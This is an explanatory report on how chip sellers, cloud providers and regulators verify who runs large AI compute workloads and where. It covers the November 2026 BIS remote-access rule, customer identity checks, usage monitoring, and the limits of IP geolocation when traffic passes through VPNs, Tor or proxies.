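# Verifying who runs a large AI workload, and where: cloud identity checks, usage monitoring and IP controls

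## What has to be verified, and who is in a position to know?

Verifying who runs a large AI workload means identifying its operator, the person or organisation that decides what it does, and establishing which countries the chips and the people behind it are in. A workload here is a computing job that trains an AI model or runs one for its users, and a large one uses many chips. Verification is hard mainly because most developers rent these chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most developers cannot afford their own data centres, so they rent from a cloud provider, a company, large or small, that keeps the chips and sells their computing power over a network. The customer can be anywhere with an internet connection.

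Governments became interested in who runs large AI workloads after they restricted the chips. The United States has limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in Malaysia or Japan. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Officials now want the companies that sell and rent chips to find out who is using them remotely. Most of the tools for this are borrowed from payment firms and exporters of controlled software, which were checking identities, monitoring usage and blocking IP addresses well before AI chips came under export controls.

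### One rental, five countries

Suppose a company in country A wants to rent several thousand chips for a few months. The chips are in a data centre in country B and belong to a cloud provider based in country C. The company never deals with the provider directly, but buys access from a reseller, a firm in country D that resells a block of the provider's capacity. The company's engineers log in through a VPN, a service that forwards their traffic onto the open internet from country E.

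Which country is the workload in? The question runs together four facts, and each has its own answer.

| Fact | In the example | Who has the most direct knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machines stand | Country B | The data-centre owner and the cloud provider |
| Where the user sits | Country A, though the login records point to E | The user's employer; the VPN company sees the user's own address |
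| Which legal entity is the customer | The reseller in D on the provider's books, the company in A on the reseller's | Whoever signed each contract |
| Who controls that entity | Unknown: perhaps a parent in a sixth country | The company itself, its owners and sometimes a public registry |

The provider's login records show only Country E, which is not the answer to any of these questions. The facts can also change separately. If an engineer flies to another country, the second changes and the others stay the same. A takeover changes the fourth overnight, even if nobody logs in and no chips move.

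Jurisdiction, a state's legal power over a matter, can attach to any of the four. Country B can send inspectors into the data centre, and Country C has power over the provider. Sanctions against a whole country usually reach the people who are in it, so the user's location matters too. The Entity List, the US trade blacklist, names particular organisations. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued a rule on rented chips in data centres anywhere outside the United States. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A company can therefore run a check perfectly and still check the wrong thing. For example, a provider can't work out where a user's parent company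 is headquartered from the user's exact location.

The closest public match to the example comes from Financial Times reporting, which ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* retells in Russian. Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing software, owns Nvidia chips in a data centre near Osaka. According to the newspaper's sources, the only customer using them is the Chinese technology group Tencent, and a Tokyo firm called NowNaw acts as intermediary. Datasection refers only to a "large customer", and everyone involved says the arrangement complied with the law at the time. Because the chips are in Japan and both their owner and the intermediary are Japanese, someone reading the delivery papers would have had no reason to suspect a Chinese user.

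### What each party sees

A chip maker knows which companies it sold to and where the goods went, but it often sells to server makers, so the buyer on record may never run a workload. Heim and Egan (2023) write in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS, that after the first sale the seller has no oversight of later transfers and no way to monitor use. Chip makers do have bargaining power, however. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. But the operators hold the customer lists that would show whether they meet that figure.

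The next party is the server seller, which builds the chips into racks. It has a purchase order, a delivery address and, if it installs or repairs the equipment, some first-hand knowledge of the building, but these may not reveal who uses the servers. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* recounts a case in Jakarta, in which Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, bought chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks of them for around $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. The user turned out to be INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that INF Tech was not on the Entity List, so even a seller who knew the name and checked it would have found nothing. Questions of control also apply to the seller, since Inspur, a Chinese firm blacklisted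 since 2023, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company.

A company in Jakarta operated the chips there, and a customer in Shanghai used them remotely. PC Gamer wrote that the chips made "their way to China", an easy mistake that confuses where the chips were with where the customer was.

The data-centre owner may be the cloud provider or only its landlord, leasing out floor space, power and cooling. A landlord knows who signed the lease, who enters the building and how much electricity the tenant draws. In a hall full of AI chips, electricity use is a fair guide to whether the chips are busy. The landlord doesn't need to know who the tenant's customers are and would not normally be told.

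The cloud provider can see more than anyone else in the chain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers already collect, based on interviews with providers and the privacy policies of large and small ones. They hold the customer's name, billing address and card details, and they log the IP address and time of each login, along with the device type and language setting. To bill customers, they record which hardware was ordered and how long it ran. To keep the system running properly, they measure power use and traffic between machines. But they promise not to look at customers' code or data, and some sell "confidential computing", a design that makes looking technically impossible. Providers can also act on what they know, because they can cut off rented access at any time. Heim and Egan contrast this with selling a chip, which the seller cannot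 recall once it has left the country.

When a customer buys through a reseller, the information needed for verification is divided between the reseller and the provider. The reseller has the end customer's contract and payment records. The provider knows which chips are in use, but it sees only the reseller's name, the reseller's payments and a large amount of usage under the reseller's account. The end customer's engineers may still connect directly to the provider's machines, in which case the provider has their login addresses but cannot tell who employs them. Unless a contract or a law requires the two companies to share information, neither can link the end customer to the chips it uses. The new US rule does cover access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

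The customer and the operator are at the end of the chain, and they may be different parties. A customer can run work for its parent company or for a client of its own, in which case someone other than the account holder decides what the workload does. The customer and the operator know all the facts that the others are trying to find out, but they have a reason to withhold them if the truth would end the rental.

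Some evidence of control lies outside the chain. According to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, Reuters reviewed Singapore business filings in November 2026 and found that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed. Megaspeed has faced suspicions that it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips, and it denies diverting any. Financing is not the same as control, but it is a tie that login records and chip meters could not have revealed.

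### IP addresses, and the services that replace them

An IP address is a number that identifies where to send data on the internet. Data travels in small packets, each carrying the address it came from and the address it is going to. When an engineer opens a session on a rented machine, that machine sends its replies to the return address on the incoming packets. If that address were false, the replies would not reach the engineer and the session would never start. Anyone who wants to hide their address from the provider therefore needs a machine elsewhere to receive the replies and forward them. VPNs, Tor and proxies, together called anonymising networks, all provide this. They differ in who runs the forwarding machine and how much that party learns.

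A VPN (virtual private network) encrypts the traffic leaving a device and carries it to a server, which decrypts it and sends it on under the server's address. The cloud provider therefore sees the VPN server's address instead of the user's. The user's internet company sees only a connection to the VPN, while whoever runs the VPN can see both the user's address and the cloud service they are connecting to. The VPN operator may well be the user's employer, since many firms route all their staff through a VPN as ordinary security. A VPN address in a login record is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing by itself.

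Tor divides this knowledge among more parties. It sends traffic through a series of relays, normally three, run by volunteers. The user's software wraps the data in a layer of encryption for each relay, and each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the packet next. Only the first relay has the user's address and only the last has the destination, so no single relay has the whole route. The destination receives the last relay's address instead of the user's.

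A proxy, the simplest of the three, is a machine that forwards requests on someone else's behalf. It often serves one program, such as a web browser, and often adds no encryption. A residential proxy forwards requests through a home internet connection, so the traffic appears to come from a household.

An IP address identifies a user only loosely, even when nobody is hiding. A whole office can share one address, and an internet provider may assign the same address to different homes in different months. Linking an address to a place requires IP geolocation, which usually means looking the address up in a commercial database that has errors of its own.

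All of these services work on the customer's end of the connection, so they neither move the provider's machines nor hide them from the provider. In the five-country example, the chips stay in country B however the engineers log in, and the provider can measure the power they draw and the hours it can bill. Heim and colleagues found a similar split in their survey of provider records. Customers can potentially falsify much of the identifying information, including IP addresses, but they would find it "highly difficult or impossible" to alter the record of what hardware they rented and for how long. They could disguise the pattern of the work, though this would probably slow the work down. The provider in country C therefore knows with near certainty how many chips are busy and where they are, but its record of who is using them is a reseller's name and an address in country E.

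(An outsider is worse off. A foreign regulator who wants to know where the machines are starts with the provider's word for it.)

### Three borrowed tools

An identity check, which banks call know-your-customer or KYC, means collecting facts about who a customer is and verifying them, at sign-up and afterwards. It addresses the third fact and, if it extends to the owners, the fourth. Usage monitoring means recording how much computing power a customer uses and in what pattern, with or without seeing the code and data. It gives more information about the workload than about any of the four facts. IP blocking means refusing connections from addresses that geolocation assigns to a forbidden place. It concerns only where the user is, and it is the only one of the three tools that an anonymising network directly affects.

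*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made the fullest early case for identity checks on customers who use AI chips. Microsoft and other researchers had already suggested the idea, and a 2021 executive order had directed the Commerce Department to combat cyberattacks by making US cloud companies verify their account holders. But in 2023 US providers still had no duty to verify customers before supplying large amounts of AI computing power, and Egan and Heim worked out what such a duty could look like.

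Egan and Heim borrowed from banking rules because banks had been in the same position as cloud providers. Banks move money for customers who may be hiding behind companies, and the state cannot watch every payment, so it requires banks to check. US law obliges them to identify customers, trace their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), monitor accounts over time and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim applied most of this to cloud providers. A provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the nationality and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the shares. It would check these against government registries, ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer was renting it out to.

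Egan and Heim wanted a ban on renting large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, a US export control list. They argued against shutting out a whole country because they thought this would push customers towards providers that the United States could not see. Logins from IP addresses in a country of concern would be only one of several warning signs, along with large data flows to or from that country and money of unclear origin. A provider that found enough of these signs would report the customer to the government.

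Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme cover only customers above a threshold, set at about the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A provider could use its billing records to tell which customers were getting close, since hours on a known type of chip can be converted into a number of calculations. The threshold would have covered a handful of developers in 2023, most of whom were already negotiating with a sales team, which is a large part of why Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light. Banks face a heavier burden because they have millions of customers. Complying with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

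A bank can see the payment it is handling, but a compute provider that respects its customers' privacy has trouble confirming what a job is for, and Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose can be difficult to verify. They also expected two evasion methods from banking, shell companies and "structuring", to carry over to computing. Structuring a payment means splitting it to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and the computing equivalent would be splitting a job, perhaps across several providers.

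The banking precedent is also relevant to enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it.

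## What do the rules now require companies to find out?

Since 19 November 2026, a company that sells advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States has had to find out who rents computing power there and where those customers' parent companies are headquartered. The duty comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds companies from the day of publication while BIS is still collecting comments on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (Where other documents write "artificial intelligence", the rule has "Super Intelligence" or SI, following a recent executive order.)

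Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, so the rule regulates shipments of chips rather than banning their rental outright. Whether a company needs a licence to send a chip to a data centre depends on whom the data centre serves.

### Section 744.24, step by step

The main provision is section 744.24 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a BIS licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered chip if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The company has to check almost all of these details. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and a transfer happens within a foreign country.

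Companies can find out most easily whether their goods are covered. The section applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that companies cannot rely on that exemption if they have reason to know of the restricted use. In that case, a server built abroad with Nvidia chips is still covered.

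A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a "Country Group D:5" country. Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran.

The amount is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Adding up the TPP of all the chips in a group gives the aggregate. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay just under the line and 758 exceed it. The National Law Review worked out the equivalent for other hardware:

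| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low for the industry. The 758 H100s fit into 95 ordinary servers and, at 700 watts each, draw about half a megawatt, but in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The next administration never enforced it. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta come to about 83 million TPP at the B200's rate, nearly seven times the new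 limit.

Egan and Heim set the threshold for their identity-check scheme at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, commonly estimated at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need about two years to perform that many. But Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations, which increase the longer a customer runs its chips. TPP measures speed, so 758 H100s appear to count the same whether a customer keeps them for a week or a year.

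The total counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a data centre with 50,000 chips and no such customers has a total of zero. The operator therefore needs to know how many chips each customer has access to and where each customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Its billing system records the number of chips but not the location of the parent's headquarters.

Spreading chips over several buildings does not help a customer stay below the threshold, because the total covers all "linked data centers". These are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Modern clouds are largely designed to work this way, so a large provider may have to treat much of its network as one data centre. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve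 restricted customers from the rest.

The rule is less clear when several customers rent the chips. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same provider. Each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not clearly settle whether the provider must add these amounts together. If the customers count separately, the provider can concentrate on a few large accounts, as Egan and Heim wanted. If they count together, it has to find out where every small customer is headquartered too, since any of them might push the total over the limit.

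### The customer's customer

The section covers computing power that a data centre supplies "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS interprets "for" broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the preamble, the explanatory part of the rule, extends it to a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company. For example, a French developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway, run its own model on them and sell access to a firm in Shanghai. The developer is both the customer and the operator, and neither it nor its parent is in a restricted country. The arrangement may still fall under the rule, because the developer is providing a model to a Chinese company.

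To find that out, the data centre would have to know who buys its customer's products. Contracts for computing power may not give it the right to ask. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies will have to amend both their own contracts and those their customers sign further down the chain.

### What a chip seller must ask, and what happens if nobody answers

A company violates section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. US export law has long defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness. Sellers could therefore already be penalized for ignoring evidence they had. The new rule adds a list of information they must collect.

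To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether any of the data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the seller has a "red flag", the export-control term for a warning sign. BIS will then presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before shipping.

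The required checks go further than the licence test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The checks must also cover ownership and control. For example, a Singapore start-up with no parent company is arguably not a restricted company even if a Beijing fund holds 30% of its shares, yet the data centre must find out about the fund's stake and the seller must be told. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Lawyers disagree about how far this focus on ownership and control changes the licence test. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes restricted customers as including companies that people or entities in the listed countries own or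 control.

The seller gets all of this information second-hand. In the earlier example of one rental across five countries, the seller asks the cloud provider, the provider asks the reseller, and the reseller asks the company that runs the workload, so each answer depends on the next one down the chain. Failing to answer has consequences under the rule, but a false answer that looks complete raises no red flag.

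A seller that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorisation and that the buyer must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance, as the National Law Review explains. BIS can also write to individual companies to tell them that particular shipments need a licence, so they know of the requirement without investigating further.

### When the use changes later

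Under an ordinary export control, the seller checks once, before the goods leave, but section 744.24 continues to apply after the chips are in place. If a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents half of them to a Chinese company, BIS regards the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the data centre needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that liability for such a transfer falls on anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

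The operator has to keep checking its customers for as long as it runs the chips. An existing customer could presumably come under the rule if a takeover changed its ultimate parent. A landlord that supplies only the building and the power is probably in a different position. YTL, a Malaysian company whose Johor site housed chips operated by a Megaspeed subsidiary, said the rule does not affect its co-location services, The Business Times reported. In the same month, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List.

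Data centres that were already serving restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Applying by then is not enough. BIS decides case by case. Those that continue without a licence risk "future export restrictions" under the regulation, which applies to data centres supplying a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the phrase. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. They also note that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

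The one exception depends on what the workload does. A data centre may supply any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content for an online shop or a social network, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must have no other use and must not generate new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 chips for recommendations without a licence, but it would need one if it also used them to train a chatbot. The data centre could not tell from the retailer's name or headquarters how the chips were being used.

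### Headquarters and location

Because the test is where a company is headquartered, a login address can wrongly suggest that a company is restricted or that it isn't. An engineer in Singapore who works for a Chinese group's subsidiary may log in from a genuine Singaporean address, but her employer is still restricted. A German carmaker is unrestricted even if its engineer logs in from Shanghai. Blocking Chinese addresses would let in the first engineer and shut out the second. Logins from China may still be a reason to ask questions.

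Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and, as the National Law Review points out, an American company that installs a chip in Virginia does none of these. A Chinese company can rent 758 H100s there without triggering the section, whereas the same rental in Norway would require a licence. WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres that US companies operate.

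The rule also now requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates to the list, but BIS's summary lists only the five. The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must then send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the type and quantity of chips. These reports show where the chips went and who took delivery, but not who logs in to them afterwards.

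### The older rule and the 50 percent test

BIS also used the new rule to announce how it reads an older one. Since November 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. Many companies took this to cover only chips that such an entity bought or received. They thought that if a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them out, the chips were for the Malaysian company.

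BIS now rejects that reading. It says the control "is not, and has never been" so narrow, and that chips are also "for" a Chinese company if that company is a data centre's exclusive or primary remote user. A primary user is one that uses more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

The two sections therefore set separate tests, and a data centre can pass one and fail the other. Both of these examples use H100s:

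| Size of data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12,000,000 TPP (744.24)? | Over 50 percent (744.23)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 chips | 400 chips, 6.3 million TPP | No | Yes |
| 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips, 15.8 million TPP | Yes | No |

The new test applies from November 2026, but BIS reads the 50 percent test as going back three years. That reading raises awkward questions for arrangements like Tencent's reported use of Datasection's chips near Osaka. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and the history of the rules gives companies some grounds to contest them. According to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the older requirement into another section in January 2025. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies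 were unsure whether the moved requirement still applied.

Nvidia's own limit, which requires non-Chinese companies to account for 51% of a data centre's business, resembles the 50 percent test but is stricter in one respect, because it counts all Chinese customers together. BIS's wording refers to a single entity as the primary user, so three unrelated Chinese companies with 30% each might all pass, but an operator that served them would be far outside Nvidia's limit. However, meeting Nvidia's limit does not ensure compliance with section 744.24. Chinese companies could rent 4,900 of the H100s in a 10,000-chip data centre without breaching Nvidia's limit. Those chips total 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the amount that requires a licence if the customers are counted together.

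### Does BIS have the authority?

For many years, BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It first took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user, because the chip stays where it is and so does the software, unless the user downloads it.

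By May 2025 BIS had begun to qualify this. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement that treated supplying chips to a cloud provider as a red flag if the provider would use them to train models for companies headquartered in China. The statement relied on older controls against weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so BIS's concern was how the model might be used. Section 744.24, by contrast, applies to a large rental whether or not anyone suspects a military purpose.

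BIS was meanwhile asking Congress for more power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export-control statute to let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items over the internet or a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

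Critics can cite that campaign as evidence that BIS cannot control remote access without a new statute, and WilmerHale conclude that its authority for parts of the rule is unclear. BIS's best answer is that it is still regulating chips. Congress has given it power over exports, reexports and transfers, and it has long set conditions on these based on what the buyer will do with the goods. On that view, a seller that ships chips to a data centre with many Chinese customers is making an ordinary export for a forbidden use.

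This defence works well for new shipments but less well for chips already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 exports nothing when it takes on a Chinese customer in 2027, so BIS has to argue that signing the customer is itself a transfer of the chips. That comes close to regulating the service. If a court read the statute narrowly, the duties on operators would be more at risk than the duties on sellers. The rule also had an unusual origin. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

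### The identity rule for American clouds

The United States came close to having a general identity check for cloud customers. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to run a "customer identification program", a term from the bank regulations that followed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The requirement would have covered the data centres inside the United States that section 744.24 leaves out.

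The proposal would have put into effect Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in 2021 to counter cyberattacks. Foreign attackers liked to rent American servers because traffic from a US address aroused less suspicion, and they rented for short periods so they could leave before investigators traced them. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who were training powerful AI models.

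The proposed rule would have required providers to find out whether each customer was foreign. They would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect a name, an address, contact details, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses the customer used. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same kind of checks. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

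The proposal would have required providers to find out who held each foreign customer's account and which people owned it, regardless of the customer's size. Section 744.24, in the November 2026 rule, focuses instead on large amounts of computing power and the country where the parent company is headquartered. Complying with the proposal would have given a provider much of the ownership information that chip sellers now request, although a list of people with 25 percent stakes doesn't always reveal a parent company that exercises control in some other way.

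The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on the proposal until the end of April 2024 and issued no final rule before the Biden administration left office. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the reports on training runs. He left in place his own 2021 order, which is the basis for identity checks. The rule of November 2026 amends only the export regulations and does not revive the proposal. However, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made some sales of H200-class chips to China possible, requires as a licence condition that the Chinese recipient check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

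### India and China

India has required something close to the American proposal since 2022. Its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud providers and VPN companies to record their subscribers' validated names, addresses and contact details, the IP addresses they use, why they hired the service and their "ownership pattern". Companies must keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves. CERT-In exempted the private VPNs that firms run for their own staff.

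The clearest effect was that ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN took their servers out of India in 2022 because they did not want to keep such records. India therefore gained no customer records from them. ExpressVPN and Surfshark still offered Indian IP addresses, but through servers in Singapore and Britain, so websites received traffic with Indian addresses from machines outside India. Cloud providers may not respond as the VPN companies did, because an AI data centre's expensive hardware and large power supply make it harder to move.

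China goes further and ties most online services to a verified identity. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that provide internet access, phone lines or domain names to get a customer's real identity and to refuse service without it. The large Chinese cloud providers also check real names, using an identity card for individuals and a business licence for companies. This system is backed by a national identity database and a police force that can follow up, and no American cloud provider has such backing for its foreign customers.

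Even so, a market developed for phone cards and bank accounts registered by one person and used by another. By October 2020 it was large enough for the Chinese government to begin a nationwide campaign against it. The names were often real and had passed the identity check, but they belonged to people who had sold or lent their identities.

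## What does an IP address show when traffic passes through an anonymising network?

The 2024 US proposal would have made cloud providers record the IP addresses their foreign customers used, and India's directive already requires such records. But when a customer connects through a VPN, Tor or a proxy, IP geolocation can at best locate the forwarding machine, which may be on a different continent from the customer.

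Even without a forwarder, people disagree about what an IP address's location means. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that advises on the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on the subject in December 2025. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) lists four meanings: where the user is, where the traffic leaves a network for the open internet, where the network's equipment is, and which jurisdiction regulates the network. Network operators can't mark which one they mean in the standard format for declaring locations, so a compliance officer who wants the user's location may instead get the place where the traffic leaves the network.

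### From an address to a place

A geolocation database is a long table of address ranges, each with one location. The companies that sell these databases combine registry records, declarations by network operators and measurements of their own, as Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, describe. (Both work for IPinfo, one of those companies.)

Five regional registries hand out blocks of addresses and publish each holder's name and postal address. But a company in the Americas can get addresses from the European registry and use them in an Asian data centre. Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser (2026), in *WHEREIS*, measured where blocks were in use and found more than 98% consistent with their registration at the scale of continents. Africa was an exception, as organisations outside the region held nearly 15% of the African registry's blocks of IPv4 addresses,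 the older and shorter kind. An employee of one registry told the researchers that staff check applicants before handing out addresses but have no routine check afterwards. The wrong records also appeared in three commercial databases. When an Asian internet provider sells a block to a European one, some databases may still list it in Asia for weeks or months.

Network operators can also publish a "geofeed", a plain file listing their address ranges and the location of each. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) found more than 5,000 of these files in November 2026, covering 1.6 million blocks. About one link in five led to a file that broke the format's rules. About 281,000 blocks appeared in more than one file, though the files gave different countries for only about 1,200 of them. One file placed an operator's block in Sydney, while another placed the same block in Singapore. The standard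 lets operators sign their geofeeds cryptographically, but Gasser and Beverly found none that were signed. A signature would prove who published a file, but not that the locations in it are correct.

Measurement doesn't depend on anyone's word. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if an address answers within 10 milliseconds, there and back, it can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Repeating this from several known places gives several circles on a map, and the machine must be where they overlap. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, give the example of a machine within 500 kilometres of Bourges in France, 500 of Cromer in England and 800 of Randers in Denmark, which has to be roughly in Belgium. Detours and congestion make many replies slower than the distance requires. A quick reply therefore rules out most of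 the world, while a slow one rules out very little. (The same principle can help to locate AI chips.)

### Accuracy on ordinary connections

Databases usually get the country right for customers who are not hiding their location. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, compared four databases with 37,302 observations in 175 countries, taken from volunteers' measuring devices and from schools with known coordinates. Each database put fewer than 1% in the wrong country. Many errors were between neighbouring countries, such as German addresses placed in France, but two databases put 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

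The databases were much less accurate at locating addresses within a country. On fixed lines the median error was between 3 and 16 kilometres, depending on the database, but on mobile networks it was between 179 and 207 kilometres. A mobile operator may use one range of addresses for subscribers spread over a wide area, and the database gives the whole range a single location. In Asia, 53–61% of the estimates were more than 100 kilometres off, compared with 9–20% in Europe. Yet Asia had the fewest addresses placed in the wrong country, so a provider that needs only the country can rely on these databases there more than the distances suggest.

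Marques and Gasser did not know where the addresses really were, so they tested four databases by checking whether each estimated location was physically possible, given how quickly the address responded to devices in known places. On 30 June 2026, the estimated country was possible for 93.6–98.7% of IPv4 addresses, depending on the database, and for 80.7–89.0% of the newer IPv6 addresses. A possible estimate may still be wrong, so these figures are closer to upper limits on accuracy than to measures of it. IPinfo, which employs Marques and Gasser, scored highest for both address types. Their sample included many routers, the machines that pass traffic along inside networks, and IPv4 routers are harder to locate than other IPv4 addresses.

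City-level results are weaker even for equipment that stays in one place. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested how well databases locate servers that network operators keep for outsiders to run connection tests. The best database placed 78.3% of these servers in the right city.

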